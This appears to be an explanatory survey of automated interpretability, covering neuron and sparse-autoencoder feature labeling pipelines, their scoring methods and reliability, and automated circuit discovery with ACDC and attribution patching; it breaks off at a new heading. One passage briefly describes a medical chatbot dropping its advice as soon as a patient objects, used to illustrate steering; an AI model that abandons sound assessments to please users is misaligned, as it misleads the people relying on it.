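# Fixed Explanation Pipelines and Open-Ended Agents in Automated Interpretability

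## What has to be done to explain a part of a neural network?

Automated interpretability is a branch of AI research that uses software, usually including a language model, to work out what the internal parts of another AI model do. It grew out of mechanistic interpretability, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. This study is necessary because engineers design a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights, but no one specifies in advance what any part of the finished network will do. The model under study is the *subject model*, and any piece of it that a researcher tries to explain is a *component*.

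### Neurons, heads, layers, features and circuits

The smallest component is the neuron, a unit that computes one number, its *activation*, from its inputs. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and each neuron computes a new activation at every token. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal neuron, which has a large activation wherever the token is "blue", an activation near zero elsewhere, and an influence on whether the model goes on to write about blue things. Real neurons are often messier. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows one neuron that responds to French text and another that is *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, in this case six different word sequences. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron in an image model that activates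 on patches of grass near animals but not on grass with no animals nearby.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the *residual stream*, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and both add their output to the stream. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

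h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention heads move information between token positions. A "previous-token head", for example, moves information to each token from the one just before it. The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original size. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. MLP layers often seem to retrieve facts, such as what the model has learned about Paris.

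Because so many neurons are polysemantic, researchers often prefer to explain *features*, directions in the space of activations that correspond to a recognisable concept. The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a mixture of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the version that Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, set out, the SAE takes a list of activations x and computes

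f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_pre) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_dec

where the W's and b's are learned weights and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The list f is much longer than x, and each entry in it is the activation of one feature. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term keeps the reconstruction x̂ close to the original, the second pushes most entries of f to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. One feature that Han and colleagues examined, in Google's model Gemma-2-2b, responds to locks in program code (the constructs that stop two processes from changing the same data at once) and ignores the lock on a door.

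A *circuit* is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together carry out a task. The best-known example consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) calls it a landmark. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", these heads lead the model to answer "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

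### Observing and intervening

A researcher can learn about a component in two ways. One is to *observe* it by running the subject model on ordinary text and recording what the component does. The most common record is a list of top-activating examples, the dataset inputs that produce the component's strongest responses. For an attention head, the researcher can also record which tokens it attends to.

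Observing when a neuron activates does not show how it affects the rest of the network. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) describes a hypothetical neuron that activates on full stops. It might be preparing the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences. Both explanations fit the same list of top-activating examples.

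To tell the two accounts apart, the researcher has to *intervene* by changing the component and observing the model's output. In ablation, the researcher sets the component's output to zero, or to its average, and sees what the model can no longer do. Activation patching is more precise. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) defines it as replacing a component's output on one prompt with its output on a different prompt and measuring the change in the model's answer. If replacing a head's output on the Mary and John prompt with its output on a prompt with other names lowers the model's preference for "Mary", the head was carrying some information about the names.

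Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream as the model generates text. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a medical chatbot that drops its advice as soon as a patient objects. The researcher records activations on pairs of texts, one that maintains an assessment and one that abandons it, averages the differences, and adds the result at every step of the chatbot's reply. The chatbot should then stick to its advice more often.

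### One neuron, eight steps

One investigation of GPT-2 Large, a bigger version of the same OpenAI model, began with the question of what makes the model write "an" rather than "a". Humans did all the work, so it is easy to see what an automated system has to take over.

*Choosing the component* took two rounds of patching. The researchers wrote a prompt about picking fruit from an apple tree, after which the model gave "an" a probability of 64%. When they changed "apple" to "lemon", the model preferred "a". They then ran the lemon prompt and replaced its activations with those from the apple prompt, one layer at a time. MLP layers 0 and 31 stood out, though GPT-2 needs layer 0 for almost everything. Within layer 31, they patched one neuron at a time. Patching neuron 892 alone restored 50% of the model's lost preference for "an" over "a", slightly more than the 49% restored by patching the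 entire layer.

*Collecting first evidence* was quick because a public website already listed the twenty texts that activate this neuron most. In those texts, the neuron's activation peaked just before the word "an".

*Proposing explanations* was hard because several explanations fit the patching result. The most obvious is that the neuron raises the score of "an", but it could also lower the score of "a", or write some other signal that a later neuron turns into "an".

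*Choosing the next test* depends on which doubt matters most. Twenty extreme examples cover only a small part of a neuron's range, so the researchers decided to look at its activations across ordinary text. They also decided to compare the neuron's output weights with the vector for each token in the vocabulary, to see whether the neuron promotes "an" directly.

*Running the test* meant passing about 10 million tokens through the model and calculating one dot product for each token in the vocabulary. This took computer time but no further judgement.

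*Reading the result* did need judgement. The model's top prediction was "an" more often at higher activations, and always at the highest. The output weights matched "an" far better than they matched random words such as "any" or "had". Both findings favour the direct account, but the activation trend was noisy and several other neurons had weights that matched "an" fairly well, so neuron 892 is probably only part of the mechanism.

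The researchers then had to *decide whether to stop*. They could have gone on to study those other neurons together, but they left the original question partly open and looked for neurons more cleanly tied to a single word.

*Scoring the explanation* is the step they skipped, at least numerically. Scoring tests a written explanation on material that was not used to write it. Han and colleagues use two scores: predictive accuracy, which measures how well the explanation predicts activations on new text, and generative accuracy, which measures how reliably text written from the explanation activates the feature. The two scores can differ. One feature in their study was labeled "English negative contractions", but it activated on "can't" and not at all on "won't" or "don't".

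A thorough investigator repeatedly chooses a test, runs it, reads the result and decides whether to stop, often forming a new explanation before the next test. Designs for automating this work differ mainly in how they handle the cycle.

### Why automate the work

Neural networks have too many parts for people to explain them all by hand. OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons in one version of GPT-2, a small model by present standards. At ten minutes per neuron, a person would need about 51,000 hours to do the same, or about twenty-five years of full-time work. SAEs add even more parts to explain. A dictionary for one layer commonly has 16,000 features, and researchers have extracted millions from larger models. Circuits are also slow to explain, because their parts have to make sense together. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that understanding the circuits its method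 found took a person a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

### Three designs

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes *workflows*, in which predefined code determines what the language model does and when, from *agents*, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. This gives three possible designs for carrying out the eight steps: a workflow, an agent, or a mix of the two.

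In a *fixed pipeline*, the programmer sets the stages, their order and the tests in advance, and they are the same for every component. The standard example is OpenAI's neuron labeling, which applies the same three steps to every neuron. A language model may write the explanation, but its output doesn't affect which step comes next. Some fixed pipelines contain no language model, such as ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits by pruning a model's connections according to a set rule.

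In a *staged loop*, the programmer still fixes the order of the stages, but a model writes the hypotheses and tests. SAGE, built by Han and colleagues, starts every feature with ten top-activating texts and four candidate explanations. A model writes a test text for each explanation, software measures the activation, and a model then accepts the explanation, rejects it, refines it or tries another text. The loop ends when every explanation has a verdict or the turns run out. HYVE, built by Khan and colleagues for circuits, allows more variety because the model writes its own code for each intervention. The order of its stages is still fixed, so after a hypothesis is refuted, the model always writes a new one without making further observations first.

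In an *open agent loop*, the model chooses which tools to use, the order of experiments and when to stop. MAIA, a system for image models presented in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), works this way. Atkinson and Feucht explain in *Automated Interpretability* (2024) that MAIA, when given a question about a neuron, can propose inputs, examine the activations and plan new experiments based on what it finds. Programmers still have considerable influence because they write the tools and instructions.

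The table shows who usually decides at each step.

| Step | Fixed pipeline | Staged loop | Open agent loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the component | Programmer, often by taking all of them | Programmer or user | User, sometimes the model |
| 2. Collect first evidence | Programmer | Programmer, sometimes with code from the model | Mostly the model |
| 3. Propose explanations | Model, or a set rule | Model | Model |
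| 4. Choose the next test | Programmer | Programmer sets the kind of test, model writes it | Model |
| 5. Run the test | Software | Software | Software |
| 6. Read the result | Programmer, through a formula | Model | Model |
| 7. Decide whether to stop | Programmer | Model, up to a set limit | Model, usually up to a set limit |
| 8. Score the explanation | Programmer | Programmer | Programmer |

Calling a system an "agent" doesn't reliably indicate how it is designed. Han and colleagues call SAGE an agentic explainer, and Khan and colleagues call HYVE an agent, but code runs the stages of both in a fixed order. Comparing a system's logs from runs on two different components is more informative. A fixed pipeline performs the same operations both times. A staged loop goes through the same stages with different tests, perhaps for a different number of rounds. An open agent loop may use different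 tools in a different order.

Some systems have features of more than one design. Haklay and colleagues instruct their circuit-explaining agent to begin each round by analysing the last results, then list three to five hypotheses and propose experiments. This resembles a staged loop, but the model picks the tools, writes the prompts and decides when to stop, so the system belongs with the open agent loops. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a coordinating model decides which specialised subagent to call, and each subagent runs its own pipeline.

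Fixed pipelines came first, with the image-neuron descriptions of Hernandez and colleagues in 2022 and ACDC and OpenAI's neuron labels in 2023. MAIA's open agent loop followed in 2024, before SAGE's staged loop in November 2025, even though a staged loop gives the agent less freedom. Both kinds of loop were extended to circuits in 2026, with the open agent of Haklay and colleagues in March and HYVE's staged loop in June.

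## How does a fixed explain-simulate-score pipeline work?

OpenAI's neuron labeling uses three language models. The subject model is GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 MLP neurons each. An *explainer*, GPT-4, writes a short label for every neuron. A *simulator*, also GPT-4, uses the label to predict the neuron's activations on text that the explainer never saw. A formula then scores the label by comparing the predictions with the real activations.

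### From activations to a score

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the explainer gets its evidence. Software runs 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data through the model and records every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, it selects the five excerpts with the highest activations.

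The explainer, GPT-4, receives these excerpts as a column of tokens with an activation beside each one. Part of the column might read "met 0, on 0, Thursday 8". A few solved examples come before the excerpts to show GPT-4 what kind of answer to give. GPT-4 then writes a phrase, such as "the main thing this neuron does is find phrases related to community" (InfoQ, *OpenAI is Using GPT-4 to Explain Neurons' Behavior in GPT-2*, 2023).

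The simulator has no access to the real activations. It receives the label and a new excerpt, and gives each token a whole number from 0 to 10. If the real activations are a₁, a₂, … and the simulated ones s₁, s₂, …, with averages ā and s̄, the score is their correlation:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

A score of 1 means the two lists rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score near 0 means the label doesn't help predict the neuron's activations. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it doesn't matter that the simulator's numbers only go up to 10.

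Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a handful of random excerpts might contain no activation to predict. The usual test set therefore combines excerpts with very high activations and random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports five of each.

OpenAI treated correlation as a cheap substitute for a causal test called ablation scoring. In that test, software overwrites the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the subject model is running. Atkinson and Feucht give a formula that amounts to:

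ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is the change in the model's next-token predictions when the simulated values replace the neuron's real ones, and D(average) is the change when the neuron's average value replaces them. The score is 1 if the simulated values leave the predictions unchanged, and 0 if they change them as much as the average does. OpenAI found that correlation tracked this score reasonably well, and mostly used correlation.

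### A label that is too broad

Suppose a neuron activates only on "Thursday", but its label is "days of the week". If the test text contains the tokens Thursday, river, table and green, the real activations are (8, 0, 0, 0). The simulator uses the label to predict the same values, so the correlation is 1.

Now suppose the tokens are Thursday, Monday, Friday and river. The real activations are again (8, 0, 0, 0), but the simulator predicts (8, 8, 8, 0). The averages are 2 and 6, so the deviations are (6, −2, −2, −2) and (2, 2, 2, −6). The products of the deviations add up to 16, the squares in each list add up to 48, and the correlation is 16/48, or 0.33. The label is equally wrong in both cases, and its score fell from perfect to poor only because the test text changed.

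Real tests are longer, which makes the error even easier to miss. If "Thursday" appears five times and "Monday" once in ten excerpts of 64 tokens each, the correlation is still 0.91.

Often the five random excerpts will not contain "Monday". Huang and colleagues work out the probability for a neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If a fraction p of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", they have about a 0.5% chance of including it. This calculation leaves out the five top-activating excerpts, which may well mention neighbouring years or days but were not chosen to test the label.

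To measure how often high-scoring labels are wrong in this way, Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed twenty words or phrases that the label covers and put each into a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covers them. The neurons activated on 64% of the strings that their labels covered (the labels' *precision*), and the labels covered only 50% of the strings that activated the neurons (their *recall*).

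One of the 300 labels was "days of the week", but its neuron failed to activate on days that did not follow the word "on", and it activated reliably on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Another neuron, with a label about small or minor changes, responded about as strongly to big ones.

These figures somewhat understate the labels' quality, because the test counts any activation above zero, however weak, while a correlation depends mostly on strong activations. GPT-4's labels had a combined precision-and-recall score of 0.56, compared with zero for labels assigned to neurons at random. The labels therefore do carry information, but much less than a score of 0.8 suggests.

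### Most neurons scored far lower

OpenAI found labels scoring at least 0.8 for "over 1,000" of the 307,200 neurons, but said that most of these neurons were not very interesting and that the vast majority of its labels scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), a later analysis of the same data, reports an average score of 0.15, with lower scores in deeper layers.

The prompt's layout is not the main reason. Lee and colleagues replaced the column of tokens and numbers with ordinary text followed by a list of the strongly activating words. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, it rose only from 0.121 to 0.124.

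The explainer's skill also doesn't fully account for the low scores. Contractors hired by OpenAI wrote labels that scored better than GPT-4's, but *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* describes both sets of scores as low. Many neurons are polysemantic, so no short phrase will predict their activations well. OpenAI tested this by looking for directions in activation space that would be easier to explain than single neurons. The procedure started from a random direction, labeled it, simulated it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulated activations better, and repeated. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. The procedure optimises the same score it reports, so 0.72 overstates how explainable the directions are, but the size of the gap suggests that the neurons were a large part of the problem.

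People who read the labels may not notice how poor they are, because a label can fit the examples they see and still predict little else. Five members of Lee's team rated GPT-4's labels for fairly interpretable neurons while looking at the neurons' activations on OpenAI's website. The labels from OpenAI's original prompt averaged 4.4 out of 5, but labels for neurons in the same group averaged only 0.23 in simulation.

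### Revising the label

OpenAI also tried an optional extra stage. GPT-4 reads the finished label and proposes possible counterexamples, software runs them through the subject model, and GPT-4 revises the label based on the activations. For the Thursday neuron, GPT-4 might propose "The shop closes on Monday". The neuron would not activate, so GPT-4 could narrow the label to "Thursday".

Revision raised the scores. It is an early staged loop inside a fixed pipeline, so GPT-4 can't choose to look at weaker activations first or ablate the neuron to see what changes. Later staged loops such as SAGE often produce better labels than a single pass.

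### Cheaper tests for millions of features

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of compute when an SAE has 131,000 features in one layer. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built Delphi, an open-source pipeline that keeps OpenAI's order of stages but changes what happens in each.

The explainer, Meta's Llama 3.1 70b, receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. Double angle brackets mark the activating words, and their activation strengths are listed after each excerpt. The label it writes is scored as a yes-or-no classifier. An SAE feature is zero on nearly all text, so Paulo and colleagues argue that the most important thing to predict is whether it activates at all.

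In *detection*, a scoring model receives the label and five shuffled texts, and answers 1 for each text that should activate the feature and 0 for each that should not. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model judges whether the marks are in the right places. In an earlier version by the research group EleutherAI, the wrong marks were on randomly chosen non-activating tokens.

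*Surprisal* uses a language model's own probabilities. If z is the label and x is a text, it computes

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where z₀ is the stock description "Various unrelated sentences". A good label should make activating texts more probable, and should do less for the others. *Embedding* is cheaper still. A small model turns the label and each text into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are, much as a search engine matches a query to documents. For both of these, the final score is the chance that an activating text ranks above a non-activating one, so 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.

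Paulo and colleagues compared the scores on 800 labels and separately asked people to rate 81 labels against texts. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Score | What it tests | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Activation strength at each token | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the right ones | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Whether a whole text activates the feature | 0.44 | 0.59 |
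| Embedding | Similarity between label and text | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | Whether the label makes the text more probable | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing and detection cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, and their scores agree with human judgments about as well or better. Differences between the two scores can also show that a label identifies the right tokens but not the right contexts. For example, one feature activates on "is" in phrases such as "This is needed because". Its label, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the scoring model classified the marked verbs as correct. The label scored 0.43 on detection because linking verbs appear in almost any text.

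On a test bed of more than 500 features, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Random labels scored 0.51, and labels for an SAE with random weights scored about 0.55. The labels therefore contain information about the features, though the scoring model gets roughly one judgement in four wrong.

The examples shown to the explainer matter as much as the test. OpenAI had found that adding examples with weaker activations lowered its scores. Paulo and colleagues found the opposite, because they tested labels on ten texts from each tenth of the activation range, whereas OpenAI's test relied more on the strongest activations. One of their features responds to "buffer" but also to "buffs" and "Buffy". Given only top-activating examples, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, and the label scored 0.74 on detection. Examples from the whole range led to a broader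 label that included Buffy and scored 0.93. For another feature, the wider sample produced a worse label. The top examples concerned food and leftovers and led to a label that scored 0.89, while the mixed examples led to a vague description of prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. A fixed pipeline has to use one sampling rule for both features, even though they did better with different samples.

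None of these tests would reliably catch the mistake about the Thursday neuron. Most features activate on less than 0.1% of the data, and the non-activating texts are drawn at random from the rest, so few of them will mention any day of the week. Fuzzing has the same weakness, because a randomly marked token in a sentence about Thursday will seldom be "Friday". Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random texts can't show whether a feature depends on a word's context or on the word alone.

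Several groups have looked for harder test texts. EleutherAI experimented with texts that activate similar features, and *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) searches for sentences that are close to the activating ones but don't activate the feature. *Generation* tests the feature on text written from the label, as SAGE's generative accuracy does. If the Thursday neuron were labeled "days of the week", sentences written from that label would mostly fail to activate it. When EleutherAI tried generation on 300 labels, a significant fraction produced no sentences that activated their features, although the model that wrote the sentences may sometimes have caused the failure.

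The difference between human and machine labels had largely disappeared by this time. Paulo and colleagues found that Llama's labels scored about as well as human ones and not much below those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, human experts with a full set of browsing tools scored lower than Delphi. EleutherAI cautions that people don't write labels to maximise detection and fuzzing scores, and that measuring how helpful a label is to people might require a different score. Its human baseline was also small, with one researcher labeling 35 features.

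### Do the labels describe causes?

A neuron may activate on years without the model using it to reason about years. Huang and colleagues tested for this with *interchange interventions*, a form of activation patching. For example, GPT-2 XL should complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The researchers replace a neuron's activation on this prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to "2001".

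They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer in this way, so they tested groups of neurons. For a concept such as numbers or locations, they ranked the neurons in a layer by how confidently GPT-4's labels linked them to the concept, swapped the top few per cent, and counted how often the model gave the expected new answer. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital.

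On most tasks, choosing which neurons to edit by their GPT-4 labels worked no better than choosing them at random. The only exception was labels about numbers. Choosing neurons whose activations on the test inputs were high for the concept and low for other words worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The comparison favours this last method because it uses the test inputs themselves, but it shows that a small group of neurons did matter and that the labels usually failed to identify it.

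The simplest defence is that the labels were never causal claims. OpenAI warned in its announcement that they describe only a correlation with the input text, not the neuron's downstream effects. That is fair, but it also means a high score doesn't imply that changing the neuron would affect anything related to its label. OpenAI's finding that correlation scores track ablation scores is a weaker defence than it looks. Ablation scoring tests whether simulated activations can replace real ones on ordinary text, and a neuron could pass that test without influencing how the model answers questions about years.

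Another reply is that single neurons are the wrong thing to explain. Huang and colleagues themselves raise this doubt, and Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features scored well above neurons on their tests. But those tests also measure activation, so the higher scores don't show whether the explanations correctly describe the features' causal effects.

Paulo and colleagues answer it more directly by writing a second kind of label. They describe a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9b that makes the model produce words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its ordinary label scored only 0.6 on detection. For features like this, they have the explainer describe the feature's effect on the output, and then score the description by intervening:

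S = average of [ log p(z | i) − log p(z | g) ]

Here z is the label, i is text that the subject model writes while the researchers change the feature, and g is text that it writes normally. S is high if i makes the label easier to guess than g does. The researchers compare interventions of equal strength because a strong enough intervention makes the model repeat the same words every time, and repetition is easy to describe.

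Labels for a trained SAE scored higher than labels for a random one. Intervention and fuzzing scores were slightly negatively correlated, so features that are hard to describe by what activates them tend to be a little easier to describe by what they do. The pipeline is still viable as a method because it can produce both kinds of label, but the results support Huang's main point that one kind is no evidence for the other.

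Huang and colleagues also point out that labels can be ambiguous, a problem that no score solves. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is often hard to tell what these labels include. It is also unclear whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a programming language instead.

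### How far to trust a score

Researchers often use these scores to decide which SAE is better or which features deserve a closer look. Both uses assume that a feature would get a similar score if someone ran the pipeline again. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on about 250 features per experiment in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It varied the source of the text, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer, and the wording of the label, one at a time.

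The main measure is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means the same features always score high, while a value near 0 means a feature's score on one run doesn't predict its score on the next. With a new random draw of examples, the value for simulation was slightly below zero in both models. The values for the two models were 0.18 and 0.07 for detection, and 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing. For every score except fuzzing, the ten or twenty best features on one draw overlapped with the best on another about as much as expected by chance.

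Rewording a label without changing its meaning left the figure above 0.8 for simulation and detection but lowered it to about 0.25 for fuzzing. Fuzzing was the score that agreed best with people's judgments in the experiments of Paulo and colleagues, but it depends too much on wording to be a good basis for judging one label on its own.

Averages over many features were much steadier. On Pythia, mean detection scores stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four very different text collections. Small differences between averages may still mean little. The random draw accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores on the same model, and SAE design for less than 7%.

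A low score is also hard to interpret, because the SAE may have found a muddled feature or the explainer may have written a bad label for a clear one. *DECODE* (2026) points out that the score alone can't distinguish these cases, so it runs three explainers and three scores side by side for a person to compare.

### Labeling pipelines in 2025 and 2026

The most visible fixed pipelines today are on Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers browse SAE features and their labels. Neuronpedia lists the method and model that produced each label. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled one feature in Gemma-2-2B "describe", using the np_max-act method. The examples on the feature's page come from 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each.

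Neuronpedia still offers OpenAI's 2023 prompt as *oai_token-act-pair*. Neuronpedia's May 2025 revision, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, adds a list of the feature's top logits, the next tokens the feature promotes most strongly. It also includes instructions to be concise and to leave out wording such as "phrases related to", which Huang and colleagues had complained about.

Newer methods show the explainer more of what the model is about to write. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes a feature that an older method labeled "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the explainer. The tokens on which it activated most had no useful pattern, but the next token was always "8". Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, modelled on the labeling that Anthropic used for its circuit research, gives the explainer a separate list of these next tokens, along with 24 tokens of context and the top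 ten logits. This method labeled the feature "say 8". Neuronpedia also offers *np_acts-logits-general* for stronger explainers, which cuts the instructions and examples and relies more on the explainer's intelligence.

All of these methods still produce one-shot explanations. When the pipeline fails on a type of feature, a person has to notice, decide what evidence was missing, and add it for every feature. The added evidence can help. In EleutherAI's experiments, Llama could not explain one feature that activated on function words and punctuation until it saw that the top logits were "her", "she" and "herself". Across features in general, though, the extra information did not significantly improve the explanations, and the explainer often fixed on irrelevant details and wrote vaguer labels.

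Another approach is to train the explainer instead of rewriting its instructions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a feature's activations on text written from its label as the training signal, and reports two Neuronpedia labels that its model improved on. One label described web development instructions, but text written from it did not activate the feature, which responded to code in the programming language Dart. The other label was "third-person singular verbs", for a feature that responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These cases are hand-picked, but both show the same error as labeling a neuron "days of the week" when it activates only on "Thursday".

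Some researchers who use the labels now account for such errors. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, generates its own short labels from top-activating examples and uses Neuronpedia's labels only as a cross-check.

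## How much of circuit analysis can an algorithm do?

Labels describe components one at a time, but most behaviours depend on many components working together. To account for such a behaviour, researchers must *locate* the circuit, by finding the components and connections the behaviour depends on, and *explain* it, by working out what each of them contributes. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) studied how researchers had mapped several circuits by hand. They concluded that a program could take over one time-consuming part of locating a circuit, a long series of patching experiments, and they wrote one called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

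### Pruning the model edge by edge

ACDC treats the subject model as a graph whose nodes are the model's attention heads, MLP layers, input and output. The residual stream lets every component directly affect every component in later layers, and each of these connections is an edge. The graph for GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.

The researcher supplies prompts that produce the behaviour and matching *corrupted* prompts that don't. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small reads "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a number above 17. In the corrupted version, the first year ends in 01, so almost any continuation is possible. ACDC runs the model on the corrupted prompts once and stores the activations. To remove an edge, it replaces the signal on that edge with the stored one and leaves the sending component's other connections unchanged.

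The search then works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the full graph and take the node nearest the output.
2. Go through the edges that enter this node, starting with those from later layers and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads.
3. Remove one edge temporarily, run the prompts, and measure how much further the model's predictions have moved from the original ones.
4. If the change is below a threshold τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise put it back.
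5. Repeat for the next node until the search reaches the input.

If G is the full model, H the graph that remains so far and H_new the same graph without the edge under test, ACDC removes the edge when

D(G‖H_new) − D(G‖H) < τ

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The formula compares H_new with H, so each decision depends on which edges the search has already removed.

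Researchers had already mapped the Greater-Than circuit by hand. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which were in the manual circuit, and they included all five component types the researchers had identified. The manual circuit has 262 edges as Conmy and colleagues encoded it, so ACDC left out about three quarters of them.

That run used a well-chosen setting, which replaced KL divergence with the task's own measure, the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones. Conmy and colleagues also tested how well ACDC separates circuit edges from other edges across a range of thresholds, where a perfect score is 1. On Greater-Than, it scored 0.85 with KL divergence but only 0.46 with the task's own measure. The manual circuits are also an imperfect standard, because the people who mapped them may have missed edges or included unnecessary ones.

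### Replacing thousands of runs with a gradient

ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests. One search for the IOI circuit took eight minutes on a single A100 graphics processor, but searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. Searches on larger models take longer because there are more edges to test and each run is slower.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of each replacement instead of carrying it out. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give the formula for edge attribution patching (EAP). The score of an edge from component u to component v is

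(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L(s)

where z_u is u's output on the clean prompt s, z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, and L is a loss that rises as the model does worse on the task. The gradient ∇_v L(s) is the rate at which the loss changes as v's input changes. The formula multiplies a slope by a distance, as if the loss followed a straight line between the two prompts. One run on the corrupted prompt and one forward and one backward pass on the clean prompt provide every number needed to score all the edges.

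The estimate can be badly wrong when the loss is nonlinear. Suppose the loss is −min(z, 1), and z is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing 3 with 0 raises the loss from −1 to 0. But the loss is constant for z above 1, so its gradient at z = 3 is zero and EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues reduce this error with EAP-IG, which adds a technique called integrated gradients. It blends the numerical representations of the two prompts in m steps and averages the gradient over the blends:

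(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇_v L(s′ + (k/m)(s − s′)), for k = 1 to m

They use m = 5. If z rises evenly from 0 to 3 in the example above, the five values are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is −1 at the first and zero at the others, so the average is −0.2 and the score is 0.6. This score is still too low, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant.

To measure what the approximation costs, Hanna and colleagues built circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small from EAP scores, EAP-IG scores and real activation patching. They then tested each circuit's *faithfulness* by corrupting every edge outside it:

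faithfulness = (c − b′) / (b − b′)

Here c is the circuit's performance, b is the full model's performance on clean prompts, and b′ is its performance on corrupted ones. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

The approximation's effect on faithfulness varied by task. In subject–verb agreement, the model is given "The keys on the cabinet" and should predict a plural verb such as "are". EAP's circuits were useless until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored an essential edge from the input to the first MLP layer too low, while EAP-IG ranked it highly. On IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patching soon passed 0.8. This gap disappeared when the loss was KL divergence instead of the difference between the two names' scores. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks, and *CircuitKIT*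 (2026), a toolkit of circuit-finding methods, recommends EAP-IG as the default.

### Two edges that back each other up

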